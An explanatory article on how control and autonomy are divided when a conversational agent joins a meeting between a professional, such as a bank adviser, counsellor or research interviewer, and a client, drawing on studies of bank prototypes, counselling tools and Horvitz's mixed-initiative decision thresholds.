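# Who controls a conversational agent when a professional advises a client

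## What changes when an agent joins a professional and a client

A conversational agent is software that converses by speech or text and may also carry out actions, such as filling in a form or preparing an order. Most research on these agents deals with one person talking to one machine. When an agent joins a conversation between a professional, such as a bank adviser, doctor or counsellor, and a client, the two people may want different things from it. Someone has to decide which of them controls the agent and how far it may act on its own.

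For example, a client meets an adviser at a bank to discuss investments, with an agent running on a device on the table between them. The adviser outlines the meeting and asks the client for her date of birth, financial goals and interests. As she talks, the agent records the conversation and fills in the matching fields on a screen. She asks that one answer stay off the record, and the recording pauses. With the adviser's help, she completes a risk profile, which regulation requires, and the agent displays a matching investment strategy. The adviser and client then adjust the portfolio together while the agent redraws it. The agent warns them when their trades would take on more risk than her profile allows.

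As part of a project to build an agent for two Swiss regional banks, Bucher, Staehelin and colleagues (2022), in *Form Follows Function*, staged and filmed a meeting between a working adviser and a client. They filmed it with two agents, one that waited for commands and one that spoke up by itself. When the client asked for privacy, the adviser had to stop the first agent's recording, while the second agent detected her request and stopped recording by itself. The recording stopped both times, but with the second agent the client depended on the software rather than the adviser to stop it.

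### Why advice is an unusual kind of collaboration

An agent's role is harder to define between an adviser and a client than between two colleagues of equal standing. Bucher and colleagues describe adviser and client as differing in knowledge, incentives, goals and "interaction rights", meaning who may ask or demand what of whom. In *Tuning in to More Interactivity*, Dolata and Schwabe (2017) call the client the expert on the problem, since she knows her own circumstances, and the adviser the expert on the solutions the bank can offer. The two parties' incentives differ more sharply than their knowledge, because the client wants an answer to her own need while the adviser represents a company that uses the meeting to sell.

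The bank also has interests of its own, though it isn't present at the meeting. *Why do you ask all those questions?* (Kilic, Dolata and Schwabe, 2017) lists the bank's reasons for wanting client data. Some of the data helps the adviser recommend something suitable, some helps the bank calculate its own risks, and some is used for marketing, for instance to estimate what a client is worth or which other products she might buy. Advisers tend to regard what they know about clients as a personal asset. At the Swiss banking group in the study, managers complained that most of this knowledge was in advisers' paper notebooks, where nobody else could read it. An agent that records the meeting therefore moves knowledge from the adviser to the bank.

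Both people also follow unwritten rules. Researchers who study conversation use the term "institutional talk" for exchanges in which people speak in roles, such as doctor and patient or adviser and client. Paul Drew and John Heritage identified three features of such talk, according to course notes from Brandeis University. Participants pursue goals tied to their institutional identities, special constraints limit which contributions are allowed, and participants draw inferences from what someone says in ways specific to the setting.

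According to the University of Helsinki's *Asymmetric communication encounters*, the professional usually has both the right and the duty to move the agenda forward by asking questions, while the other person may have little chance to do more than answer. Heritage, writing on medical consultations, found that doctors word questions in ways that convey the answer they expect, which narrows what a patient can fittingly reply. For example, "No chest pain?" invites the patient to say no.

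A conversational agent has no established role in a meeting between a professional and a client. In *When a computer speaks institutional talk*, Dolata, Kilic and Schwabe (2019) drew on interviews and a workshop with bank clients and advisers. They concluded that advice depends on a clear division of roles and on implicit scripts that offer a virtual assistant no specific role. When an agent asks the client a question, it uses a right that belongs to the adviser. If it corrects the adviser in front of the client, there is no convention for how any of them should carry on. Banks have not settled the agent's role either. In *AI-driven advice with MCP*, the Swiss Bankers Association lists defining the role of agent-based advice among the first steps that banks have to take.

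Even software that never speaks can disrupt the relationship between adviser and client. Kilic and colleagues had 36 test clients each attend two sessions with real advisers. In one, the adviser took notes with pen and paper; in the other, adviser and client built the client's profile on a shared screen. Fifteen clients preferred paper, thirteen preferred the screen and eight had no preference. Several wondered why the bank needed so much information. With paper, small talk and data collection had blurred together, whereas the screen made the data collection obvious, and clients were warier of this "third actor" than of a human adviser with a pencil. The researchers then rebuilt the tool so that each new entry immediately changed a projection of the client's future wealth. Five of eight new test clients preferred that version to paper, and one preferred paper. A trial with eight people acting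 out a scenario can detect only a strong effect. Still, the two trials together suggest that clients were bothered less by the machine itself than by questions whose purpose they could not see.

### The separate powers that make up control

Controlling an agent means being able to start, direct, correct, stop or overrule it. When a professional and a client meet with an agent present, it helps to ask separately who may address it, what it may say or do without being asked, who sees its output, who can correct or stop it, and who is responsible for what it does.

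Without being asked, the ten advisers and banking experts whom Bucher and colleagues interviewed claimed the agent as their own. They saw themselves as its main users, though some would welcome clients questioning it directly. A client who can ask the agent for a second opinion relies less on the adviser's. Similarly, a risk warning protects the client only if the agent can give it unprompted, since an adviser who is pushing an unsuitable product has little reason to ask for one.

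Dolata and Schwabe note that bank software was normally visible only to the adviser, who could turn the screen towards the client. Clients who bring their own software reverse this arrangement. Chung, Xu and Pollack (2026) point out in *Rethinking Health Agents* that when patients or their families consult a chatbot by themselves, the clinician cannot see the advice they received, and the chatbot often lacks the patient's records.

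Answering for the agent is more a burden than a power, but it belongs on the list because it helps identify bad combinations of the others. For example, a professional may have to answer for what an agent does without being able to see or stop it.

In ordinary practice, different people hold these powers, and this was true before agents could talk. Herijgers, van Charldorp and Pander Maat (2019), in *Human-human-computer triads in institutional encounters*, analysed 16 mortgage consultations that they had filmed at a large Dutch bank in 2013. During these meetings the adviser turns the screen so that everyone can read it, and says "we" will now make the calculation. The software shows one empty field after another and finally the largest loan the customers can get. Only the adviser may operate the computer, but the customers watch the typing, interrupt when an entry looks wrong, and sometimes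 answer the question on the screen before the adviser has read it out. They therefore share the view of the output and have an informal power to correct what the adviser enters.

Herijgers and colleagues call this arrangement a triad because both people treat the computer as a third participant in the conversation. The software could not take a turn on its own initiative, and its contributions were fixed in advance. A conversational agent can speak unprompted and generate new contributions, so controlling the keyboard no longer guarantees that the adviser controls the conversation.

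A medical system from Google divides the powers differently. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes g-AMIE, an agent that interviews a patient by text with no physician present. During the interview it may not offer a diagnosis or recommend a treatment for that patient, and a second program checks every reply and can remove such advice. Afterwards the agent drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either authorises the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The physician is accountable for the decision and can rewrite any part of the proposed advice, but cannot steer or halt the interview, which ends before the review begins. The patient sees the agent's proposed diagnosis only if the physician releases it.

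### Two ways to measure autonomy

Autonomy, meaning how far an agent speaks or acts without being told to, is separate from control. Some designers argue that an agent can be highly autonomous while people keep a great deal of control. Engineers have graded automation for decades, starting with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. The agent in the bank is hard to place on a single scale like this because it records everything without being asked but makes no decisions.

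In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The agent in the bank does much of the information gathering, since it listens and fills in the form. It also does a fair share of the analysis when it compares trades with the risk profile. The adviser and client choose the strategy. How much the agent does to carry out actions depends on the bank. Many of the advisers whom Bucher and colleagues interviewed wanted the agent to prepare trades but wanted to check and execute each one themselves.

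Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes the work left to people and can add new demands for coordination. For example, an adviser who no longer takes notes has to check the notes that the agent takes. The researchers therefore evaluate a design mainly by its effect on human performance, and also by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors.

A newer scale starts from the person's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by what is left for the user to do:

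1. Operator. The user plans and directs the work. The agent acts when called upon; it may make suggestions, but carries none of them out without approval.
2. Collaborator. User and agent both plan and do parts of the work. The user can edit what the agent produces and take over its tasks at any time.
3. Consultant. The agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking over.
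4. Approver. The agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past, needs something like a password, or reaches an action that requires consent.
5. Observer. The user can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues describe one imaginary agent, with the same tools and the same request, at all five levels. They argue that the designer decides an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and even a program that can only do sums is highly autonomous when it runs all day unsupervised. An earlier scale by Morris and colleagues ties autonomy more closely to capability, with higher levels becoming possible as AI advances. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, covers both scales. The word "consultant" means the AI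 in the earlier scale and the human in the later one. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts Feng and colleagues' five user roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

In a meeting of three, a level on the autonomy scale is not very informative unless one also specifies whose role it describes. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which works when one person gives an agent a task. In the mortgage consultations, the adviser is an operator, while the customers are closer to observers but cannot switch the agent off. With g-AMIE, the patient talks to the agent, but the approver is a physician who was not there. That physician can also rewrite the agent's draft, which the scale allows only a collaborator to do.

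If autonomy is a design decision, researchers can test which setting works best. In *Trust Formation in Financial Advisory Services with Conversational Agents*, Nadig (2022) ran experiments in two Swiss banks with a prototype called Mo, partly to find the degree of autonomy that best serves trust. But the choice also distributes authority between people, and there are five main positions on how to distribute it. The table gives each in its usual form. Sign-off means that a professional must approve the agent's advice or action before it takes effect. Escalation means that the agent passes a case to a person because a rule or its own uncertainty requires it.

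| Position | Who may address the agent | What it may do unasked | Who sees its output | Who can correct or stop it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional's command | Professional | Nothing of substance | Professional, who decides what to show the client | Professional | Professional |
| Autonomy that varies with the task | Professional; client for some tasks | More in some tasks, less in intimate moments | Usually both | Professional, whatever the task | Often left unstated |
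| Sign-off | Client, during the interview | Interview the client and draft advice | Client sees the questions; professional sees everything | Professional, before advice takes effect | Professional |
| Escalation | Client | Decide routine cases | Client; professional for escalated cases | Professional for escalated cases; the organisation sets the rules | Disputed |
| Client's control | Client | Whatever the client allows | Client, who decides what to share | Client | Disputed |

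People who hold these positions disagree about whether a professional's review improves the result, how shared control affects trust between client and professional, and who is responsible for the agent's errors.

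## The case for an agent that acts only on the professional's command

Bank clients and advisers have different hopes and fears about having an agent in their meetings. Dolata, Kilic and Schwabe discussed the idea with both groups in the interviews and workshop for *When a computer speaks institutional talk*. The agent would take questions in ordinary speech, follow the context and answer from online data. People's reactions depended on their position in the meeting and their unspoken assumptions about what advice is. An adviser who sees the meeting as a relationship between two people has a good deal to lose from a machine that supplies answers, while a client who comes to the bank for an answer has little to lose.

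The bankers whom Bucher and colleagues interviewed in 2020 often described the personal relationship with a client as their main asset. They feared that an agent taking part on its own initiative would damage that relationship, so they wanted to direct it by command. One adviser, who said that "IT should never dominate," wanted information ready in the background, where he or the client could call it up, and objected to an agent that announced news with a "ping" while people were talking.

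An adviser cannot know in advance what an independent agent will say. According to Bucher and colleagues, advisers feared that the agent might contradict them and that they might lose face in front of the client. If the agent waits for a command, the adviser chooses when it acts and can prepare the client for what she is about to see.

An agent that acts only on command can still do a lot of work. The bankers wanted it to write the minutes, fill in the regulatory forms and remind them of topics they had forgotten to raise. The researchers compare this role to an obedient secretary's. They also suspect that advisers preferred it partly because they felt threatened by software that might outperform or replace them, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond what the advisers say.

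### What ten bankers imagined

Each interview took place by video call and lasted about 90 minutes. The ten interviewees, all men between 30 and 50, worked for the two banks in the project, and their employers encouraged them to take part. In the last part, the interviewees, none of whom had tried a prototype, described in their own words how a meeting with an agent might go.

All of them preferred an agent that people direct, but they gave it more freedom as they went on imagining the meeting. The adviser who objected to the ping also complained that having to ask the agent for a chart of Apple's share price would disrupt the conversation. He would rather it picked up the topic by listening and put the chart on a screen. Bucher and colleagues found many such contradictions, some within a single interview, and grouped them into three tensions: control versus autonomy, a conversation of two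 versus three, and an agent that assists versus one that acts as an expert.

### How students judged Box and Pius

To get the client's view, the researchers had 49 students, most of them on master's courses, watch the two filmed meetings in March 2021 as homework for a course on computer-supported cooperative work. The agent that waited for commands, which the researchers call Box, was a cylindrical loudspeaker with no name and no voice. When asked for six months of Amazon's share price, for example, it showed a graphic on the table, and the adviser did all the explaining. Pius, the agent that spoke up by itself, was an animated man in jeans, shirt and tie on a separate display. He spoke Swiss German, smiled, waved, introduced himself, explained the charts and said goodbye.

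The students described what happened and how it felt from the client's point of view, compared the two agents and picked a favourite. Most favoured Box on control. Many thought the adviser sometimes lost control of the conversation when Pius was there. One wrote that Pius seemed to do all the work while the adviser looked "a bit useless", and that the student would have felt stupid and annoyed in the adviser's place.

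The students liked Box because it did not interrupt, but they disliked the interruptions needed to give it commands. One called this Box's main failing, saying that the adviser had to keep breaking off to instruct the agent, except while it was collecting data, and that the switches were abrupt. Many students wanted an agent that noticed what people needed without being told.

People were similarly divided over whether the conversation should have two participants or three. More than half the advisers expected an agent with humanlike speech to distract from the personal conversation. One imagined a touchscreen table that lit up with information, and did not want anything resembling "a person next to me". Yet most advisers described an agent that would display a stock chart and explain the latest developments, and some could picture it greeting the client and asking her questions. Many students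 found Pius more pleasant to deal with, partly because he explained what he was doing.

Students trusted Pius less with private matters. In both films, an "off" sign appeared when the client asked to pause the recording. One student found the sign reassuring in the film with Box, but suspected in the film with Pius that the recording was still going on, because Pius seemed like a person in the conversation and "therefore like a person always listening". Others felt that two people were questioning the client and that this intimidated her.

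Advisers first gave the agent routine jobs, then a larger role in subjects where they felt less sure of themselves. Almost all of them saw a use for an expert agent on mortgages and inheritance law, which good advice can include. One adviser could imagine it contributing almost everywhere from the strategy discussion onwards while "I just stand next to it". Students who watched Box attributed all the competence they saw to the adviser. With Pius, they divided the credit between adviser and agent, and one complained that Pius had introduced himself as a note-taker and then answered the client's financial questions, which made the adviser seem less capable. Only a few students saw harm in this, and most regarded adviser and agent as a good team. *Does Social Presence Increase Perceived Competence?* (2022) examined the effect on perceived competence in a separate video survey.

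This evidence gives the advisers' position some support, but less than the preference for Box suggests. Box and Pius differed in face, voice, gestures and name as well as initiative, so the students' unease may have come from the animated man as much as from his speaking unasked. The researchers could have helped to separate these explanations by filming a plain loudspeaker that updated the screen unasked, or an avatar that kept quiet until someone addressed it, but they filmed neither. They also report what "most" or "many" students thought without giving counts.

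The students were not clients, either. Bucher and colleagues defend using them on the grounds that young people account for the largest growth in new investors and that students in earlier research could put themselves in a client's place. But the students had no money at stake and had never met the adviser. The bankers' central claim is that an intrusive agent damages a relationship built up over time, which nobody can observe in a film of strangers. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test their ideas in a real advisory meeting. They concluded that the agent's independence should vary with the task, which differs from the advisers' initial position.

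### Agents that only the professional can see

In one version of this position, the client cannot see or hear the agent, so it cannot interrupt her or contradict the adviser in front of her. *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling* (Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of three common ways to use AI in counselling by chat or email. The software summarises messages, flags risks or drafts replies in the counsellor's workspace, and the client corresponds with the human counsellor.

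Experimental evidence suggests that such help can change what clients read. The paper cites a randomised trial of HAILEY, a program that suggested small changes to the messages of 300 peer supporters on TalkLife, an online support platform, and empathy in the conversations rose by 19.6%. But peer supporters are not trained professionals, and more empathetic wording does not necessarily help clients recover.

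*CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a field test in which professional counsellors used CAIA (Counselling AI Assistant). The tool shows the email correspondence on the left of the screen and keeps nearly all its output in closed panels on the right. After each message from the client, it updates its summaries, hypotheses about the client's relationships and suggestions for the next step. The counsellor sees these only after opening a panel, and can edit them. The design follows feedback from practitioners, who said that AI tools should never impose themselves on the counselling.

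Over four weeks, 34 counsellors used CAIA while corresponding with 13 trained students who played clients. The 31 counsellors whom the researchers could track opened panels 1,128 times, or about 36 times each, counting two ordinary tools for notes and highlighting. They most often opened the suggestions on method (190 times) and the hypotheses (178 times), the two functions that interpret a case rather than summarise it. So counsellors who were free to ignore the agent consulted it on matters of professional judgement. Everyday use would probably be lower, since Steigerwald and colleagues had asked the counsellors to explore the tools, and the counsellors largely went through the panels in their on-screen order. Counsellors answering email also have time to read the panels, unlike an adviser who is face to face with a client.

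In *The Interviewer's Perspective*, Liu, Dai and McGrenere (2026) tested hidden AI help in live research interviews. Research interviewers don't give advice or sell anything, but like advisers, they have to steer a conversation while keeping the other person at ease. The prototype, ProbeAssist, displays an AI panel beside the video call on the interviewer's screen, while the interviewee sees an ordinary call.

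Eighteen people with experience of such interviews each conducted three short ones, on time management, team projects and relations with supervisors. The same research assistant played the interviewee every time, answering from her own experience and leaving room for further questions. She was presented to the interviewers as a genuine recruit until the session ended. The first interview had no AI. In one of the other two, ProbeAssist showed a brief summary with a few keywords to pursue, but only when the interviewer clicked a button. In the other, it offered a complete follow-up question whenever it detected that the interviewee had finished an answer. The researchers varied the order of these two.

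| Average per interview | No AI | Keywords on request | Full questions, unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions asked | 5.83 | 9.83 | 8.72 |
| Questions drawn from the AI's suggestions | none | 3.39 | 3.00 |
| Questions the interviewer devised alone | 5.83 | 6.44 | 5.72 |
| Length in minutes | 10.12 | 13.76 | 12.65 |
| Interviewer's own rating of quality, out of 7 | 5.56 | 6.04 | 5.90 |

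Interviewers asked more questions with either kind of help, and the AI's suggestions added to their own questions instead of replacing them. Some of the gain came from longer interviews. With help on request, the number of questions rose by 69%, but the number per minute rose by only about 24%. The interview without AI also always came first, so by the later ones the interviewers had warmed up and got to know the interviewee.

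Interviewers rated their sense of control at 6.28 out of 7 when the AI waited for a click and 6.21 when it volunteered questions to them alone. The comparison wasn't clean, because one version gave keywords and the other gave full sentences. Still, it suggests that professionals can accept a good deal of initiative from an agent if they alone decide what reaches the other person.

The interviews that followed support the same conclusion. Participants accepted the AI as a tool or a junior assistant but not as an equal co-interviewer, and they insisted on having the "final call". "If AI directly talks to my interviewee, then it's definitely seizing my control," said one. They wanted control partly because they felt responsible for the interviewee. Another participant said she would disregard a prompt to dig further if the interviewee looked upset.

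The agent still affected the professional when it was hidden. When ProbeAssist advised moving on, one interviewer wondered whether it was a mistake to want to ask more. Another said that an AI that judged her questions would make the interview feel like an exam. Good suggestions could be worse than bad ones, because interviewers could dismiss a bad one at a glance but had to weigh a good one against their own plan while still listening. One said she felt inferior when the AI suggested a better question than hers, and described "creative shadowing", in which the AI's idea displaced the one she had been forming.

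Liu and colleagues heard only the interviewers' side, so their study cannot show whether the other person notices the divided attention or minds it. Consent is also a problem when the client cannot see the agent. In their paper on counselling, Steigerwald and colleagues observe that clients may reasonably assume that only a human is reading their messages. Any bias in the software then reaches them through a counsellor who believes the judgement is her own. Under time pressure she may accept suggestions uncritically, and over the years her own skills may fade. Steigerwald and colleagues hold that clients deserve a choice about the AI's involvement, but worry that too much disclosure could disturb the relationship. That worry is hard to reconcile with the case for command, which rests on protecting the client's trust. A client who finds out later that an agent was reading along may trust the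 professional less than one who knew from the start.

### Broken conversations and passive clients

Critics argue that requiring commands causes the interruptions it is meant to prevent. Smashing Magazine's *How To Enable Collaboration In A Multiparty Setting* (2023), an article on a bank agent called Mo, argues that direct orders to an AI seem unnatural when several people are talking, and recommends an agent that fits into the turn-taking. The students who found Box abrupt and the adviser who did not want to explain to a machine that he needed a chart would agree.

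Clicking a button is quieter than giving an order, but it also has drawbacks. ProbeAssist took an average of 3.3 seconds to respond to a request, compared with 1.9 seconds for questions it suggested unprompted. Meanwhile, the interviewee sat through a silence she couldn't explain. One interviewer found herself listening for a chance to click instead of listening to the answer, and another called asking for help "extra work". The researchers built the prototype in 2025 on an OpenAI speech model. A faster model would shorten the wait, but the interviewer would still have to read the result.

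Those who favour command can answer that the agent may work unasked as long as it shows the results only on request. CAIA already does this, updating its analysis after every client message but leaving the panels closed. The adviser who wanted the Apple chart had a similar arrangement in mind. Bucher and colleagues took him to mean that the agent should find the chart itself and let him decide whether to bring it into the discussion at once or later. Liu and colleagues also recommend starting with help on request, with a setting that lets interviewers allow the agent more initiative as they gain experience. They suggest preparing answers in advance to reduce the delay.

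This reply deals with most of the interruptions, but it gives up part of the original position, because an agent that prepares charts in the background has to listen to the whole conversation. The professional then controls only what appears on the screen. When the client in the film asked for a pause, she cared about what the agent heard.

The other half of the objection is that the client watches someone else operate the agent. One student noticed that Pius removed interests from the client's profile as she talked about them, without waiting for the adviser, and thought this gave her more of a say in the decision. Advisers rarely mentioned the client's role, but some who did would welcome a client who asked the agent questions herself, which partly answers the objection. She could then command the agent too, though the adviser would still run the meeting. She couldn't do so if only the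 professional could see the agent.

Defenders can also argue that the professional uses control on the client's behalf, as an interviewer would by ignoring a prompt to press someone in distress. This is a good reason to let a professional silence an agent, but a weaker reason to let an adviser with products to sell decide whether the agent speaks at all. The makers of Box seem to have recognized this problem. Their agent did almost nothing without a command, but it automatically displayed a warning when a trade exceeded the client's risk profile.

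## The case for letting the agent's independence vary with the task

If an agent must wait for commands except to give risk warnings, its independence already varies with the task. Some designers want it to vary throughout the meeting, arguing that people need different things at different moments. For example, a client may begin by explaining that she is getting divorced and needs to know what she can afford. An agent that spoke up at that point would be intruding. Half an hour later, when she and the adviser are comparing funds, the same agent could help by showing charts unasked.

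Bucher and colleagues reached this view from the conflicting wishes in their interviews. Many of these wishes concerned different parts of a meeting, so an agent that changed during the meeting could satisfy more of them than one with a fixed setting. The researchers call this approach "form follows function", after the architect Louis Sullivan. The agent's form is its manner of speaking, autonomy and role, and its function is whatever the people need help with at the time.

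### More automation without less control

The advisers in those interviews feared that a more independent agent would leave them with less control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers have long assumed the same trade-off, and he attributes this to the scales they use. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, the computer offers no help at level one and ignores the human at level ten, so more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman replaces this single scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, so that a design can score high on both.

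His everyday example is the phone camera, which does most of the work of taking a picture but still lets the photographer decide how it looks. The camera sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands. The photographer sees the picture before taking it, can touch the screen to move the focus, and can edit the result afterwards.

Shneiderman says this combination requires a continuous display of whatever the user is working on, actions that are quick, incremental and reversible, and feedback after each action. When designers leave these out, automation does take control away from the user. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed its automatic flight-control system could not fail. They left the system out of the user manual, and the pilots had no training in switching to manual override.

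Shneiderman favors combining high automation with high human control for some tasks, but not all. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. He observes, however, that in medical care, portfolio management and legal advice there may be time to reflect on a recommendation or consult a colleague. The need for speed is therefore a weak reason to let an agent act alone in an advisory meeting. The main reason to allow it is to spare people interruptions and extra work.

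A medical example is more like the bank's case. After surgery, a simple drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine, with little automation and little control. A more automated pump could choose doses from sensor readings, but sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. Another pump lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses and a limit on the total. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger, uses machine learning to choose a suitable dose, explains to the patient why there are limits, and lets a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

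He places this last design high on both axes. But the patient and the hospital share the human control in it. The patient decides when to ask for pain relief, while the hospital monitors the pumps and can step in. A single axis for "human control" adds their shares together. That does little harm when both want safe pain relief. But when an adviser has products to sell and a client has savings to protect, the same total could mean that the adviser has nearly all the control.

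Shneiderman also acknowledges that researchers lack objective measures of control and autonomy, so a designer's claim that an agent is both highly autonomous and highly controllable is hard to check. Shneiderman's argument shows that the two can coexist, but whether they do in a particular meeting depends on details such as whether the adviser can undo what the agent has done. The adviser can easily remove a chart from a screen, but can't undo the agent telling the client that the adviser's favourite fund is expensive.

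### Three principles for designing the agent

Bucher and colleagues turned the argument into three design principles for advisory meetings. The first is to separate control from autonomy and set each to suit the task. During the portfolio discussion, the agent could volunteer information or recommendations, but in more intimate moments it would only follow the adviser's instructions. In both cases, the adviser could control and correct its output.

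The second principle is that the agent should use fewer social cues, such as a voice, a face or gestures, when the client is confiding in the adviser, and more when there is something complicated to explain. Earlier research by Schuetzler and colleagues had found that people disclose less about themselves to an agent with many such cues, and the students' unease about Pius, the animated man, suggested the same. But an agent that can talk and gesture is better equipped to explain a complicated investment proposal than one that can only show a chart.

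These two considerations conflict when a conversation is both intimate and complex. A widow who has inherited a portfolio may need an explanation of tax rules and also some privacy to talk about her husband. Bucher and colleagues do not say which consideration should take priority. It is probably safer to let the adviser do the explaining, with the agent's material on the screen, because a client who feels watched may withhold facts needed for good advice.

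The third principle is to fit the agent's role to its function. The agent would be a subordinate while adviser and client are getting to know each other, and an expert when they discuss investments. The people present should be able to tell which role it has. This would avoid the confusion over whether Pius was a note-taker or an expert. Bucher and colleagues prefer one agent with several roles to a separate agent for each, citing experiments by Luria and colleagues in which people preferred a single agent that changed its presence from task to task.

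Bucher and colleagues use Shneiderman's separation of control from autonomy to justify an agent that is sometimes a third participant in the conversation. Shneiderman would object to part of this, because he argues that computers are not teammates or collaborators and that designers who treat them as such build worse tools. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, reports that the dispute over tools and teammates continues, and takes the middle view that an AI system can be both tool and collaborator as long as people keep the leading role and the final authority.

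Bucher and colleagues cite an experiment by Hinds and colleagues in which people took more responsibility for a task when the robot helping them looked like a machine and had a subordinate role. If the same holds for advisers, an agent that acts as an expert could make them feel less responsible just when the advice becomes difficult. They would still have the authority to correct the agent, but they might use it less.

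### Mo and its three speech patterns

The research project behind these principles combined the two kinds of agent from the start. The University of Zurich's project page for *Heinzelmännli* ("little helper") describes an assistant that understands Swiss German, carries out individual commands and works in the background, but also becomes an "interaction partner" for the adviser and the client.

Mo, the prototype for Swiss bank meetings, projects its output onto a tabletop that the adviser and client can both see, and they move content around with physical tokens, according to Smashing Magazine. Like the agents in the films, Mo takes notes, redraws the portfolio as it changes and warns against risky trades. It has a visible character and acknowledges actions with a short "mhm" or "ok". Because they share the display, the client does not have to wait for the adviser to turn a screen towards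 her.

The designers compared three ways of talking to such an agent:

| Speech pattern | What sets off a trade | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Someone addresses the agent and gives an order | People know when it will act | The order interrupts the conversation |
| Conversational | The agent infers an intention from what people are saying | Nobody has to stop and instruct it | It may take a suggestion for a decision |
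| Conversational confirmation | One person proposes the trade, the other agrees, and the first confirms | It follows the way people normally settle things | The designers report no test of it |

The conversational pattern caused trouble when people adjusted the portfolio. They named many shares they were only considering, and the agent could not reliably tell an option from a decision. It entered a transaction after the first remark that sounded like a decision. Users found this surprising, unpredictable and often irritating.

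The designers' remedy is conversational confirmation. If the adviser proposes buying 20 shares, the agent carries out the trade only after the client says yes and the adviser repeats that they will buy. The designers recommend this pattern for collaborative advice, the conversational pattern for recording information, and commands as a fallback when the agent has not understood.

The proposal also gives the client more power over a trade, because conversational confirmation requires her agreement, whereas under the command pattern the adviser could order one alone. How much this protects her depends on what the agent accepts as agreement. Clients say "yes" and "okay" to show that they are following an explanation, and a client who defers to her adviser may agree to something she hasn't understood. The agent can also misunderstand details that adviser and client agree on, such as the number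 of shares, so they would still need to see the trade on the table before it took effect.

Language models have improved a great deal since Smashing Magazine published the article in 2023, so a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Some of the difficulty would remain even with better speech recognition, because people often talk about a purchase before they have made up their minds.

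Mo already checked with the people at the table when it was not fully confident that it had recognised a transaction. They could correct a mistake by touch or with a dial. The designers chose these methods because saying the words again might produce the same error.

What advisers did in practice also supports a mixture of patterns. In a 2024 follow-up, Bucher and co-authors found that advisers who had wanted an agent in the background used commands in one part of the encounter and conversation in another. This is better evidence than what bankers imagined in the 2020 interviews. But it concerns what works for advisers, which does not necessarily improve the advice or the client's say in it.

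### When to act, ask or stay silent

Varying the agent's independence requires some way to determine when it acts. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a general rule in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Because a user's wishes are often uncertain, software should weigh the likely benefit of acting against the likely harm of being wrong. Mutlu still teaches this rule, in a 2026 university lecture, as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

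Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted to schedule something, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit. Its designers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

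The calculation uses expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. If *p* is the probability that the user wants an action, then:

Expected value of acting = *p* × value of a wanted action + (1 − *p*) × value of an unwanted action

The agent does the same calculation for asking and for staying silent, and chooses the option with the highest value. This produces two thresholds. The agent stays silent below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

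Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wanted action is worth 1 and silence is worth 0. Asking interrupts the person, which subtracts 0.2 whether or not she wants the action. If she does, she says yes and the agent goes ahead, for a net value of 0.8. If she doesn't, the net value is −0.2. If *p* is the probability that she wants the action, the expected value of asking is *p* − 0.2, so asking is better than silence when *p* exceeds 20%.

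Now suppose that showing a wrong chart costs 1, while making a wrong trade costs 9. The expected value of acting is *p* − (1 − *p*) for the chart and *p* − 9(1 − *p*) for the trade. Comparing each with the value of asking gives the upper thresholds:

| The agent should | For a chart | For a trade |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Below 20% | Below 20% |
| Ask | From 20% to 80% | From 20% to 97.8% |
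| Act unasked | Above 80% | Above 97.8% |

An agent that was 95% sure in both cases would show the chart but ask about the trade. The same rule gives it more independence with the chart than with the trade, without anyone having to choose a level of autonomy for the meeting.

The thresholds also shift with the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, and the threshold falls. In a bank, the agent could treat any interruption as more harmful when the client is distressed.

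But if the designer applies this only to questions, unauthorised trades can become more likely. Suppose that in the example the penalty for asking is 0.5 instead of 0.2. The agent now stays silent until it is 50% sure, as one would hope, but it also trades without asking once it is 94.4% sure, instead of 97.8%. A bank that never wants a trade without consent should require consent as a fixed rule and use the calculation only for actions that people can easily undo.

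Conversational confirmation fits well with Horvitz's approach. When the client agrees to the adviser's proposal, the agent gains evidence about what they want without interrupting them, and the adviser's final confirmation adds more. The agent gets much of the benefit of asking while demanding little of the two people, who would probably have said these things anyway.

Horvitz supplements the calculation with other safeguards. The user can always start or stop the service directly. When LookOut cannot determine the exact day of a meeting, it shows the whole week, since doing less correctly can still be useful. If the user ignores a question, LookOut waits a while and then withdraws. In manual mode it acts only when the user clicks, but it can show a red mark whenever it would otherwise have offered to help. The user can then see the intended action by moving the cursor over the icon. This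 resembles the quiet help that many advisers wanted.

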